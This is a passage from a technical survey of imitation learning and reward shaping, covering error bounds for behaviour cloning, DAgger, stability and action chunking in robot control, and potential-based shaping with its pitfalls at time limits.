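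Sharing one policy across all time steps is the easiest condition to meet, since nearly all practical systems use one network for the whole task. A network's parameters can take infinitely many values, so $\ln|\Pi|$ must be replaced by a measure of how many of these choices give noticeably different policies. For a simple softmax policy with $d$ parameters, this measure is roughly $d$ times a logarithm that includes $H$, so the horizon has only a slight effect. But a longer task may also need a more complicated policy, and then the measure grows with $H$ even though all steps share the same policy.

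The policy class must also contain the expert's policy, a condition known as realisability. Training must make $D^2$ small too, which is a strict requirement because any difference between two actions counts as a disagreement. This requirement is reasonable when the agent chooses between red and blue doors, but often unattainable when it chooses a steering angle.

### Experts who act at random

The proof needs a deterministic expert. If the expert sometimes chooses at random, two runs of the expert's own policy would disagree with each other, and $\rho$ is no longer useful. Foster and colleagues use a different argument here and get a loss of order

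$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\ln|\Pi|}{N}} + \frac{R\ln|\Pi|}{N}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\big(V^{\pi_E}(s_t)-Q^{\pi_E}(s_t,a_t)\big)^2\Big]$$

up to a logarithmic factor in the second term. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect the return. A driver who passes obstacles on the left or the right at random adds nothing to it if both sides are equally good.

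In the worst case, $\sigma$ is as large as $R$. With dense rewards, the loss is then of order $H\sqrt{\ln|\Pi|/N}$, which is still proportional to $H$ for a fixed number of demonstrations. But the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given loss now grows in proportion to $H^2$, and halving the loss takes four times as many. If no single choice by the expert can raise or lower the expected return by more than a constant, the number grows only in proportion to $H$.

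### What querying the expert can add

Foster and colleagues also proved that, when the class contains the expert and the steps share a rule, no method of querying the expert improves on these bounds for every policy class. Their example for deterministic experts has two states, and an agent stays in whichever one it starts in. An episode starts in the second state with probability $1/(56N)$, and the two possible experts act differently only there. In $N$ episodes the learner will probably never see that state, so it has to guess which expert it is imitating, and a wrong guess loses a point on every step of those rare episodes. The expected loss is therefore at least a constant times $H/N$. Querying the expert doesn't help, because the learner can't get to the state it needs to ask about. Recoverability doesn't help either, since $\mu$ is already 1.

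Querying the expert has an advantage over cloning when the policy uses a separate rule for each step. A version of DAgger with the logarithmic loss then has a bound of order $\mu\ln|\Pi|/N$, up to logarithmic factors, whereas cloning's bound has $R$ in place of $\mu$. When all steps share one rule, the DAgger bound is about $\mu H\ln|\Pi|/N$, which is better than cloning's only if $\mu$ is well below 1.

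This is compatible with Li and Zhang's finding that labels on request could replace many demonstrated steps, because Li and Zhang counted labels and Foster and colleagues count episodes. With one label per episode, Li and Zhang's method needs many more runs by the learner.

### The experiments

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues cloned experts that were neural networks. For each task, they recorded $N$ expert episodes of $H$ steps, trained a randomly initialised network on them, and compared its average reward with the expert's. The new network had the same architecture as the expert, so the policy class contained the expert. They also scaled the rewards so that the expert averaged about 1 at every horizon. With this scaling, a plot of the loss against the horizon is flat if the unscaled loss grows linearly and rises if it grows quadratically.

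| Task | What the policy does | Loss as $H$ grows, with $N$ fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Controls six joints so that a simulated figure walks | Roughly flat |
| BeamRider | Picks one of nine actions in an Atari game from the screen image | Flat or slightly falling |
| Car | Changes lanes to avoid obstacles and reach a goal | Rises slightly |
| Dyck | Completes a string of brackets so that all of them close in the right order | Rises |

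The Walker2d and BeamRider experiments used horizons from 50 to 500 steps and varied the number of demonstrations. In one Walker2d run with 500 demonstrations, the estimated Hellinger distance between the clone and the expert was a good predictor of the clone's reward. The improvement in BeamRider may come from the additional state-action pairs in longer episodes.

Dyck is the text-generation task, with a small transformer as both expert and clone. A longer string of brackets needs a more complicated policy, which would explain the rising loss. To check this, Foster and colleagues measured the size of the expert network's weights, a rough, indirect indicator of complexity. The weights grew with the horizon, much more for Dyck than for Car, which fits the theory.

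The flat lines are good evidence that quadratic growth is not inevitable, but weaker evidence for the logarithmic loss in particular, because squared error did about as well on Walker2d and Car. Squared error failed on BeamRider even with 500 demonstrations, but the authors suspected numerical trouble or poor tuning.

### Why does DAgger still help in practice?

Many robotics researchers have found that DAgger beats cloning, which seems to conflict with a theorem that querying the expert has no general advantage. Foster and colleagues reply that these comparisons usually didn't isolate the effect of the loss function; the early DAgger papers, for example, used hinge losses or squared error. Foster and colleagues also expect querying to have real benefits, but for reasons other than the horizon.

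DAgger can need far less data than cloning when part of the expert's policy is hard to represent. In a two-step example, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern and the second is simple. A clone has to learn the complicated pattern, which can take an arbitrarily large number of demonstrations. DAgger needs only a few episodes, because it can get the first action wrong and learn from the expert's labels how to correct the mistake with the second.

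Exploration is another possible benefit. In their example, one state reveals which expert the learner is imitating, but the expert never goes there. An algorithm that deliberately visits this state learns the right policy almost at once. DAgger doesn't seek out the state and does no better than cloning, so this example can't explain DAgger's track record. The authors call both examples somewhat contrived.

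*Physical AI* gives some support to the view that supervised learning isn't the main cause of cloning failures. It cites a comparison of six offline algorithms on eight robot-manipulation tasks, in which policies trained to imitate human demonstrations solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods could not. When a clone fails, the survey recommends checking data coverage, the amount of history given to the policy and the training choices before attributing the failure to supervised learning itself.

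### When the class doesn't contain the expert

A likelier explanation for many robots is misspecification, meaning that no policy in the class can reproduce the expert. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as a self-driving car that can't read a traffic officer's hand gestures and a humanoid robot whose joints differ from a person's. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) describes a simple case in which the expert mostly picks actions at the two ends of a scale, but a linear softmax policy can only assign probabilities that rise or fall steadily along it.

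Even the best available policy then does worse as the task gets longer. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) measures misspecification by the chance that this policy departs from the expert at least once in an episode. If the policy can't avoid making an average of one mistake per 1,000 steps, it departs in about 10% of 100-step episodes and 18% of 200-step episodes.

Cloning may also fail to find the best available policy. Suppose the class contains only two policies and episodes have 100 steps. Policy A matches the expert in 999 episodes out of 1,000, but in the other it gives the expert's action a probability of 1% at every step. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 99.6% at every step of every episode. The average logarithmic loss per episode is 0.46 for A and 0.40 for B, so cloning picks B. But B departs from the expert in 33% of episodes, and A in 0.1%. In the locking corridor,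 A would lose about 0.1 points and B about 18. With 10-step episodes, cloning would still pick B, but B would depart from the expert in only 4% of them.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that, with plenty of data, the clone's squared Hellinger distance to the expert is at most about $H\ln W$ times that of the best policy in the class. $W$ is the largest ratio between the probability the expert gives an action and the probability any policy in the class gives it, which is 100 in the example above. If $W$ is unbounded, there is no guarantee. For a deterministic expert with dense rewards, the extra factor of $H$ makes the bound on the loss quadratic in $H$ again.

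Foster and colleagues had found that the logarithmic loss avoids this factor under misspecification, but they measured misspecification with the $\chi^2$-divergence, which is stricter than the Hellinger distance and can be infinite even when that distance is small. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Rohatgi and colleagues.

Rohatgi and colleagues also describe an estimator that compares policies on whole episodes and replaces the factor of $H$ with a constant. It requires no interaction, but the optimisation is impractical for large policy classes. They prove that, in the worst case, no method that minimises a sum of separate losses for each step can avoid the factor of $H$, even with unlimited data. The result also covers Ross and Bagnell's method of training one policy per step with the expert's help. However, the best policy in their worst case has a squared distance of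 only $2^{-H}$ from the expert, which is too small to matter at 100 steps, so the proof doesn't show that every such method must do badly on realistic tasks.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that a learner that is bound to make some mistakes has to try things out to discover which mistakes are serious. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the demonstrations and trains a policy on it. To save time, these methods often start training runs from states in the demonstrations. Under misspecification this can be wasteful, since a robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point may be unable to get that far by itself. They recommend also starting from states the robot can reach, such as those from its own imperfect attempts.

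### When the expert makes mistakes

Querying the expert also outperforms cloning in some cases where one language model learns from another with the same architecture, so misspecification can't be the whole explanation. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu et al., 2026) suggests that the expert's mistakes are responsible. In the paper's model, noise replaces the expert's action with probability $\eta$ at each step, and the learner has to do as well as the expert would without the noise.

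If an expert in the locking corridor accidentally takes the wrong door once in 20 squares, only about one demonstration in 170 gets through all 100 squares, and only about one in 28,500 gets through 200, so the later squares hardly appear in the data. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations can have to grow exponentially with the horizon $H$, even if the learner knows the noise distribution exactly. If instead the learner walks the corridor and the expert labels the squares it reaches, 95% of the labels are correct in every square, and the number of episodes needed grows no faster than $H^2$.

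They tested this on a small transformer that adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes out the intermediate results. With an accurate expert, cloning learned faster than any of the querying methods. They then gave each of the expert's symbols a 20% chance of being corrupted. After the first corrupted symbol, they corrupted all the rest, so that a mistake was permanent. Cloning now learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert, while their own querying method reached perfect accuracy. Two standard querying methods also failed. The main difference was that these sampled the learner's symbols at random during training, whereas the successful method always used the symbol to which the learner assigned the highest probability.

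## Why can errors grow exponentially when actions are continuous?

Both the quadratic bound and the guarantee for the logarithmic loss require the clone to match the expert's actions exactly, which it usually can't do when the actions are continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues consider an expert whose action depends on a single number between 0 and 1 and never changes abruptly. From $N$ examples, a learner can get within about $1/N$ of the right action everywhere, but in the worst case it never matches that action exactly, however large $N$ is. The imitation error $\varepsilon$ is then 1, so the bound $\varepsilon H^2$ is $H^2$, which is more than the $H$ points the clone can lose.

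With continuous actions, we therefore need to measure how far the clone's action is from the expert's. Let $\Delta$ be the root-mean-square distance between the two actions at each step, on states the expert visits, summed over the episode. A clone can make $\Delta$ very small, but whether it performs well depends on how small deviations evolve once the clone is acting.

### Stability

A system is exponentially stable if the effect of any disturbance shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step, apart from a possible increase at the start. To define this precisely, compare two runs of the same system with different starting states and different actions. There must be constants $K \ge 1$ and $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 such that

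$$\|s_{t+1}-s'_{t+1}\| \;\le\; K\lambda^{t}\,\|s_1-s'_1\| \;+\; K\sum_{j=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-j}\,\|a_j-a'_j\|$$

If $K = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, two robot arms that start 10 mm apart and receive the same commands are at most 1.2 mm apart after 20 steps. If their commands differ by 1 mm at every step, this adds at most 10 mm to the gap.

A system can be stable in open loop, when the actions are fixed in advance, or in closed loop, when a policy chooses each action after seeing the current state. If the clone and the system are stable together in closed loop, compounding is limited, and the lost return is at most $K(2+L)\Delta/(1-\lambda)$, where $L$ is the most the clone's action can change per unit of change in the state. With the figures above and $L = 1$, the bound is $30\Delta$ for any horizon.

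The demonstrations show only that the expert keeps the system stable. The clone reacts a little differently, and its reactions can make a deviation larger.

### A deviation that grows by 5% a step

Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a system whose state is a single number. Let $s$ be the distance in millimetres from where the expert would be, and let

$$s_{t+1} = \pm 1.05\, s_t + a_t$$

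The sign is fixed but is not given to the learner. The expert corrects a deviation by choosing $a = -1.05s$ if the sign is plus and $a = +1.05s$ if it is minus, which brings the state back to 0 in one step. If the demonstrations only show the expert at state 0 taking action 0, they are identical for both signs.

Near 0, any smooth deterministic policy that copies this behaviour is roughly a straight line, $a = bs$. Each step then multiplies the deviation by $1.05 + b$ or by $-1.05 + b$, depending on the sign. No value of $b$ brings both multipliers below 1.05 in absolute value. With the safest choice, $b = 0$, the deviation grows by 5% a step in either case. A clone that uses the wrong expert's policy more than doubles the deviation at every step.

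A deviation of 1 mm that grows by 5% a step becomes 11.5 mm after 50 steps and 131.5 mm after 100. Going from 50 steps to 100 therefore multiplies the deviation by 11.5, and going from 100 to 200 would multiply it by another 131.5. Under quadratic growth, each doubling of the horizon would multiply the deviation by 4.

### Two systems the data cannot tell apart

This system is unstable when left alone, so it may not be surprising that cloning fails. The main theorem concerns systems that are stable both in open loop and with their own expert. The proof needs a state with at least two components, $x$ and $y$, and an action with two components to match. For one setting of its parameter, the construction is:

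| | Next $x$ | Next $y$ | Expert's action on $x$ | Expert's action on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | $1.2x + 0.3y + a_x$ | $-0.3x + 0.6y + a_y$ | $-1.2x - 0.3y$ | $0.3x$ |
| System 2 | $-0.95x + 0.3y + a_x$ | $0.6y + a_y$ | $0.95x - 0.3y$ | $0$ |

Without any action, deviations die away in both systems. In System 1, they die away because a positive $x$ pushes $y$ down, and a negative $y$ then pulls $x$ back.

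In the demonstrations that start in this region, $x$ is always 0. Both experts then choose $a_x = -0.3y$ and $a_y = 0$, and $y$ shrinks by 40% a step in both systems, so the recordings are identical. A clone that copies them must also include $-0.3y$ in $a_x$, but it can add any multiple $bx$. The $-0.3y$ term cancels the influence of $y$ that kept System 1 stable, so each step multiplies $x$ by $1.2 + b$ in System 1 and by $-0.95 + b$ in System 2. Even the best compromise, $b = -0.125$, makes the size of $x$ grow by 7.5% a step in both. If the clone copies expert 1 exactly, it performs perfectly in System 1, but in System 2 it more than doubles the size of $x$ at each step.

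Since $x$ starts at 0, something must cause the first deviation. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore start half of the episodes in a separate region, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that a finite number of examples can't determine. The expert moves from there exactly to $x = 0$, but the clone lands slightly to one side, and its later reactions enlarge the gap.

The learner could avoid this growth by doing nothing, which is safe in both systems. But it would then fail to copy $-0.3y$, and more data would not reduce that error. Either way, it does badly in at least one of the two systems.

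### What the theorem covers

Let $\Delta_N$ be the size of $\Delta$ that a good learner can reach with $N$ demonstrations. For every learning algorithm that returns a smooth deterministic policy, the theorem gives a system and an expert for which

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\ge\; c\,\min\Big\{1.05^{H}\,\Delta_N,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\}$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $M$ limits how sharply the policy can curve. This is the $\exp(\Omega(H))$ result, meaning that the ratio of lost return to $\Delta_N$ grows at least exponentially with $H$ until it reaches the cap. If $\Delta_N$ falls as $1/N$, going from 100 to 200 steps while keeping the bound constant takes about 130 times as many demonstrations.

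The theorem restricts the policy but not how the algorithm finds it, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning, which trains on recorded data without interacting with the system, if the data consist of these demonstrations. Access to the reward doesn't help, because the reward is the same for every system in the proof. Inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction has the same problem. Given the system's dynamics, a learner could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable. Replacing the imitation loss with a sum of rewards is therefore not enough, because the learner needs information about the system that the expert's recordings don't contain.

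Adding random noise to the clone's actions doesn't help either if the noise has the same distribution in every state. More complex policies can escape, as the one-number system shows:

- A policy can alternate between the two experts' corrections. One of them is right, so a deviation of 1 mm reaches at most 2.1 mm and is gone within two steps.
- A policy with a memory can work out the sign from how the system responded to its first action.
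- A policy can pick one of the two corrections at random at each step. A deviation then has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten steps, though a surviving one is about 1,700 times its original size.
- A deterministic policy without memory can switch between the corrections according to the size of the deviation, but it has to switch abruptly, so it isn't smooth.

These tricks stop working if the system is unstable in open loop and its state has enough components. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the loss can then grow as $2^H\Delta_N$, up to a cap, for any policy learned from the expert's demonstrations alone, even one with memory. For 100 steps, their proof needs a state with at least 43 components.

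The other exception is when the expert's states are spread smoothly over the whole state space and the expert keeps the system stable. The loss from plain cloning then grows only in proportion to the horizon. In the two-system example, the states are not spread this way, because $x$ is always 0 in the recordings, so they never show how the expert would correct a nonzero $x$.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained clones on the system built for the proof. As training went on, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the deviation during deployment rose. Random actions kept the system closer to its target than any of the learned policies did, because the system settles when the actions don't depend on its state. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but in a system designed to produce it, so it is little evidence of how often ordinary robots behave this way.

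### Action chunks

Many robot policies predict a chunk of several actions and execute them without looking at the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable in open loop, even though controllers normally benefit from frequent feedback. The clone can't react to its own deviation during a chunk, so the deviation has time to shrink.

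Suppose that a deviation shrinks by 10% at each step of a chunk, but that the clone's reaction multiplies it by 5 whenever it plans a new chunk. If the clone plans at every step, the deviation grows 4.5-fold per step. With chunks of 16 actions, it shrinks by about 7% per chunk. The chunk length needed to make the deviation shrink grows only with the logarithm of the reaction factor, so a factor of 25 instead of 5 would double the length. With long enough chunks, the total squared deviation is at most the squared error on the demonstrations times a constant that doesn't depend on the horizon.

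Chunking works only if the clone executes the whole chunk. If it predicts 16 actions but carries out only the first, it still reacts at every step. The theorem also assumes that the predicted chunks are consistent with some stable system, though not necessarily the real one, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee this.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on Tool Hang, a simulated robot task that requires a precise insertion. The expert was a trained policy that acted only on the current state, and the clone could see that state in full. The clone succeeded much more often when it executed a few actions at a time instead of one, regardless of how many actions it predicted. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the arm's low-level controller, which steers the arm towards each commanded position and so should make the system stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has no such controller,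 and executing several actions at a time made the clone much worse there.

### Noise during the demonstrations

Because of the lower bound, the only option for systems that are unstable in open loop is to change the data. Zhang and colleagues analyse the technique from the University of Washington slides, in which random noise disturbs the expert's controls. In the two-system example, this noise would push $x$ away from 0, and the recordings would show whether the expert responds with $-1.2x$ or $0.95x$.

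The recording has to contain the action the expert intended, not the noisy one the robot executed. Some demonstrations also have to be free of noise, because noise can shift the robot's average path, and a clone trained only on shifted paths keeps an error on the normal path that more data can't remove. With an equal mix of noisy and clean demonstrations, the squared deviation is at most proportional to the horizon times the clone's squared error on the mixed data. This bound requires the expert to keep the system stable, and both the system and the policies to be smooth.

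The noise doesn't have to reach every possible state. It pushes the system furthest in the directions where errors grow most easily, so the clone gets the most examples of corrections in those directions.

In the MuJoCo experiments, the experts were again trained policies. On HalfCheetah, sufficiently strong noise made cloning about as good as DAgger and DART, a method that repeatedly adjusts the noise to the clone's errors. Zhang and colleagues collected all their data in advance, without running the clone. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse than simple noise. In DAgger's case, this was because early clones performed so badly that the states they reached were of little use.

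On HalfCheetah, the strongest noise changed each component of the action by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. This noise improved the clone when the recordings contained the intended actions, but ruined it when they contained the noisy ones. The share of clean demonstrations made little difference once there were enough noisy ones. These results are encouraging for simulated robots, but the paper acknowledges that equal noise in all directions may not suit a physical robot doing delicate work.

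### Do chunks work because they limit compounding?

Chunks are now standard in robot imitation learning, but they might help for reasons unrelated to stability. For example, a person operating a robot may pause before pulling a drawer open. A policy whose only input is the current image has no record of how long it has waited, so it may move too early or never move. A chunk can contain the whole pause. Researchers call an expert who acts this way non-Markovian, because the next action depends on more than the current state.

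**Delayed policies.** Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunks with a policy that chooses a new action at every step, but bases it on what the robot observed several steps earlier. In their theoretical setting, the system doesn't enlarge a deviation by itself, and a policy's action shifts by at most as much as the state does. A policy that reacts at every step can then add the full deviation again each time, which doubles it and leads to growth of order $2^H$. With chunks of $m$ actions, all $m$ depend on the deviation at the start of the chunk. Each can add that amount once, so the deviation grows at most $(m+1)$-fold per chunk, and the loss is of order

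$$(m+1)^{H/m}\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ now stands for a limit on the error at each step. For $m = 10$, this is growth of about 27% a step instead of 100%. It is still exponential unless the chunks get longer along with the task.

The delayed policy has the same upper bound, although it makes as many decisions as an ordinary clone. The benefit comes from the older observation, which the clone's recent errors have not yet affected. Lazzati and colleagues also prove that chunks can't improve on this rate in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues' bound doesn't grow with the horizon, but they assume that deviations shrink during a chunk, whereas here they may persist.

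The experiments used human demonstrations, 50 for each task in the Libero benchmarks. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the best chunk length or delay for each benchmark.

| | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (average of 90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

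A policy with a fixed delay performed as well as a chunked policy on Libero but worse on Tool Hang. Picking a new delay at random for each step closed most of the gap. Lazzati and colleagues' explanation is that a chunked policy resembles a group of models because it learns to predict each action from several earlier observations, while a fixed delay uses only one of these predictions. Training several separate networks and combining them raised the success rate on Tool Hang to 87.6%.

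They also measured how much the demonstrators on each Libero-90 task seemed to depend on the past. This had little correlation with how much chunks helped, so they concluded that pauses and similar habits only partly explain the benefit and that less compounding of errors also contributes.

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give compounding errors a smaller role. Their policies predicted 15 actions from the two most recent images, and the researchers varied how many of these the robot executed before planning again. On four simulated tasks, executing several actions worked best for policies trained on human demonstrations, while executing one or only slightly more worked best for policies trained on an expert that used only what the policy could see.

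They examined compounding on one of these tasks, in which a robot screws a leg into a table. With 100 demonstrations from the expert without hidden memory, the best number of actions to execute was 4, which suggests that compounding did matter. Increasing the demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 lowered the best number only slightly. Three rounds of DAgger-style human corrections also had little effect on it, even where they improved the success rate.

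A longer memory had a larger effect. With 1,000 demonstrations from a scripted expert with hidden habits, policies given 12 to 20 images succeeded in up to 93.2% of attempts while executing fewer than 4 actions at a time. The best policy given two images succeeded in 90.6% of attempts while executing 6 actions at a time.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested whether deviations shrink during a chunk. At many points in twelve simulated manipulation tasks, Goyal added a small error to one action, about as large as the policy's usual error, and replayed the remaining actions unchanged. Goyal classified a state as stable if the fitted trend showed the deviation at least halving over the measurement period, and as amplifying if it showed the deviation at least doubling. Both labels also required the direction of the trend to be statistically clear.

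Over 24 steps, most states were neither stable nor amplifying. In each task, at most 5.5% of states were stable and between 3% and 31% were amplifying. Over 8 steps, between 40% and 85% were amplifying. On Lift, a simple task of picking up an object, the amplifying share was 69.7% over 8 steps and 21.1% over 24. Deviations usually grew quickly at first and then levelled off, so measuring over a short period overstates how long the growth lasts. Replanning at every step often stopped the clear growth but rarely made the deviation shrink.

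### Do the studies conflict?

The three studies differed in what they measured: success with delayed observations, the best number of actions to execute, and what happened to a single injected error. The apparent disagreement between Lazzati and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues may come partly from the amount of data, since fifty demonstrations per task is in the range where Zeng and colleagues would also expect compounding to matter. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the tasks and experts also differed.

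Zeng and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues about experts who act only on the current state. On Tool Hang, chunks helped even with such an expert. Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons: there were only 100 demonstrations, and the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, so keeping just the successful attempts can make the demonstrations look as if the expert had used hidden information. Both reasons are plausible, but testing them would require repeating the Tool Hang experiment with more data and a more reliable expert.

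Goyal's measurements are harder to reconcile with the theories. Lazzati and colleagues assume that a deviation cannot grow while the actions stay fixed, but in Goyal's measurements it often did. This may be partly because Goyal tracked a task-related quantity and not the complete state. A deviation in speed, for example, shows up in position only later.

Zhang and colleagues' definition of stability allows a deviation to grow at first, but it must then shrink. They credit stability for the success of chunks on Tool Hang, but Goyal found that 1.4% of the demonstrated states there were stable over 24 steps and 31.3% were amplifying. Deviations that shrank by less than about 3% a step would not have counted as stable in this test. But if they shrank that slowly, the clone in the earlier example, whose reactions multiply a deviation by 5, would need chunks of at least 56 actions. On Tool Hang,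 a few actions at a time were enough to make a large difference, so stability is probably not the whole reason that chunks help there.

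## How does a shaped reward introduce bias, and how does it add up?

Behaviour cloning uses no reward, so a wrong reward caused none of the failures described so far. A reinforcement learner that trains in the states it reaches avoids one cause of compounding error, but what it learns there depends on the reward. If the shaped reward ranks policies differently from the intended reward, more training can make the agent better at the wrong task. Whether this happens depends more on the form of the shaping term than on its size.

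### Shaping terms that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a family of shaping terms that never change which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a score for each state, and pays the agent the discounted change in that score:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To prove that this is harmless, take any sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ and add up the discounted shaping terms:

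$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] \;=\; \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes: the potential of every state in between appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends remain. If $\Phi$ is 0 wherever an episode ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent did. The same holds for a task that never ends if $\Phi$ is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, because $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ then shrinks to nothing. With $\tilde J$ for the expected return under the shaped reward, every policy therefore satisfies

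$$\tilde J(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

The agent has no influence over its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that this preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. A policy that is 3 points worse than the best is still 3 points worse after shaping.

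Starting the sum at a later state gives the matching result for the Q-function, $\tilde Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Every action in a state has the same $\Phi(s)$ subtracted from its value, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

Consider a corridor of 20 squares with open side rooms, where the only reward is 1 point for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. Let $\gamma$ be 1, and let $\Phi$ be $-0.05$ times the number of steps to the goal, so the potential is $-1$ at the start and 0 at the goal. Shaping then adds 0.05 for each step toward the goal, subtracts 0.05 for a step into a side room, and adds 0.05 for the step back out. This helps an agent early in training because it gives feedback at every step. An agent that reaches the goal collects exactly 1 point of shaping reward in total, however many side rooms it visits on the way.

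### Is the potential form the only safe one?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescalings such as multiplying the reward by a positive number, any other change to the reward may lead to a worse policy "unless further assumptions are made" about the decision process. The proof shows that for each shaping term of another form, some task exists in which adding it changes the best policy, though that task may not be the designer's own. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, calls this a partial converse because it depends on an assumption about how states can change. The notes also trace the other half of the theorem, which guarantees that certain shaping terms leave the best policy unchanged, to work by Porteus in 1975.

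Some shaping terms preserve the best policy without being potential-based. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the shaping term $F = r$, which doubles every reward. Doubling leaves the best policy unchanged, but the term's total depends on what the agent does, so it isn't potential-based. This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem, which had already set rescaling aside, but it does show that "only potential-based shaping is safe" is too strong. A designer who knows the task well could also add a bonus to actions already known to be best. A designer who knows nothing about the task and still wants a guarantee is left with the potential form.

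### Episodes that end

The proof holds only if $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ vanishes, and this condition is easy to violate when a time limit stops the episode. Suppose that in the 20-square corridor, $\Phi$ is 0.1 times the number of squares the agent has passed, and 0 at the goal. Suppose also that the agent can stand still and that the episode stops after 100 steps. An agent that walks to square 19 and waits there has collected 1.9 points of shaping when the time runs out. An agent that enters the goal loses those 1.9 points on its last step and keeps only the 1 point for the goal. Waiting therefore earns more, even though every shaping term has the form the proof requires.

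*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes the fix, which Grześ published in 2017. The program treats the potential as 0 at the last step of every episode, whatever state the agent is in. The waiting agent then also loses its 1.9 points and ends with nothing. A newer version of the *Reward Shaping* notes proves the equivalent result for potentials that vary with time, where the final cost needs its own correction.

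Researchers disagree about whether a time limit should count as the end of an episode. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, set the potential to 0 at time limits too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, keep the ordinary potential when their 324-step limit stops an episode, and calculate that the leftover term has a weight of only $0.99^{324}$, or about 0.04.

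The right choice seems to depend on what the limit is for. If it is part of the task, the potential has to be 0. But many programs use the limit only to interrupt training, and add an estimate of the return the agent would still have earned. That estimate is for the shaped reward, so it contains $-\Phi(s_T)$, which cancels the leftover term. Setting the potential to 0 would then introduce an error.

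### Potentials that depend on the action

Advice is often about actions, such as "take the red door here". A potential can include the action, with $F = \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$, but the shift in the Q-function then differs between actions:

$$\tilde Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$$

In the original corridor with 100 squares and open side rooms, the Q-values in square 40 were 60 for the correct door and 58 for the wrong one. If a designer favours the correct door by giving it a potential of 5 and the wrong door 0, the shaped values are 55 and 58, because shaping subtracts the potential from each Q-value. An agent that picks the higher shaped value therefore takes the wrong door. To correct for this, the agent must add $\Phi(s,a)$ back before it compares actions.

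In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues went further with a method meant to convert any advice into a potential. The agent learns $\Phi$ by TD learning, using the negative of the advice as its reward. Once $\Phi$ has settled, the shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ equals the advice on average. They argued that the agent only had to add back the initial potential, $\Phi_0$, so if $\Phi$ started at 0 there was nothing to add.

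Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), including Harutyunyan, found the mistake in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. The sum of shaping terms from step $t$ onwards telescopes to $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, the negative of the potential at that step. The 2015 formula is correct only for the first decision. After that, an agent that adds no potential back is maximising the task reward plus the advice, and bad advice can change its best policy.

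An experiment confirmed this in a grid of four squares, where the goal gave 1 point and an "expert" gave 1 point for each move away from it. The converted advice kept the agent from learning the shortest path, even when it began by exploring at random half the time. Adding back the current potential, $\Phi$, fixed this, but with good advice the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without advice. As positive advice accumulated, $\Phi$ became more negative, so adding back its latest value subtracted more than the earlier shaping had added. This discouraged the recommended actions.

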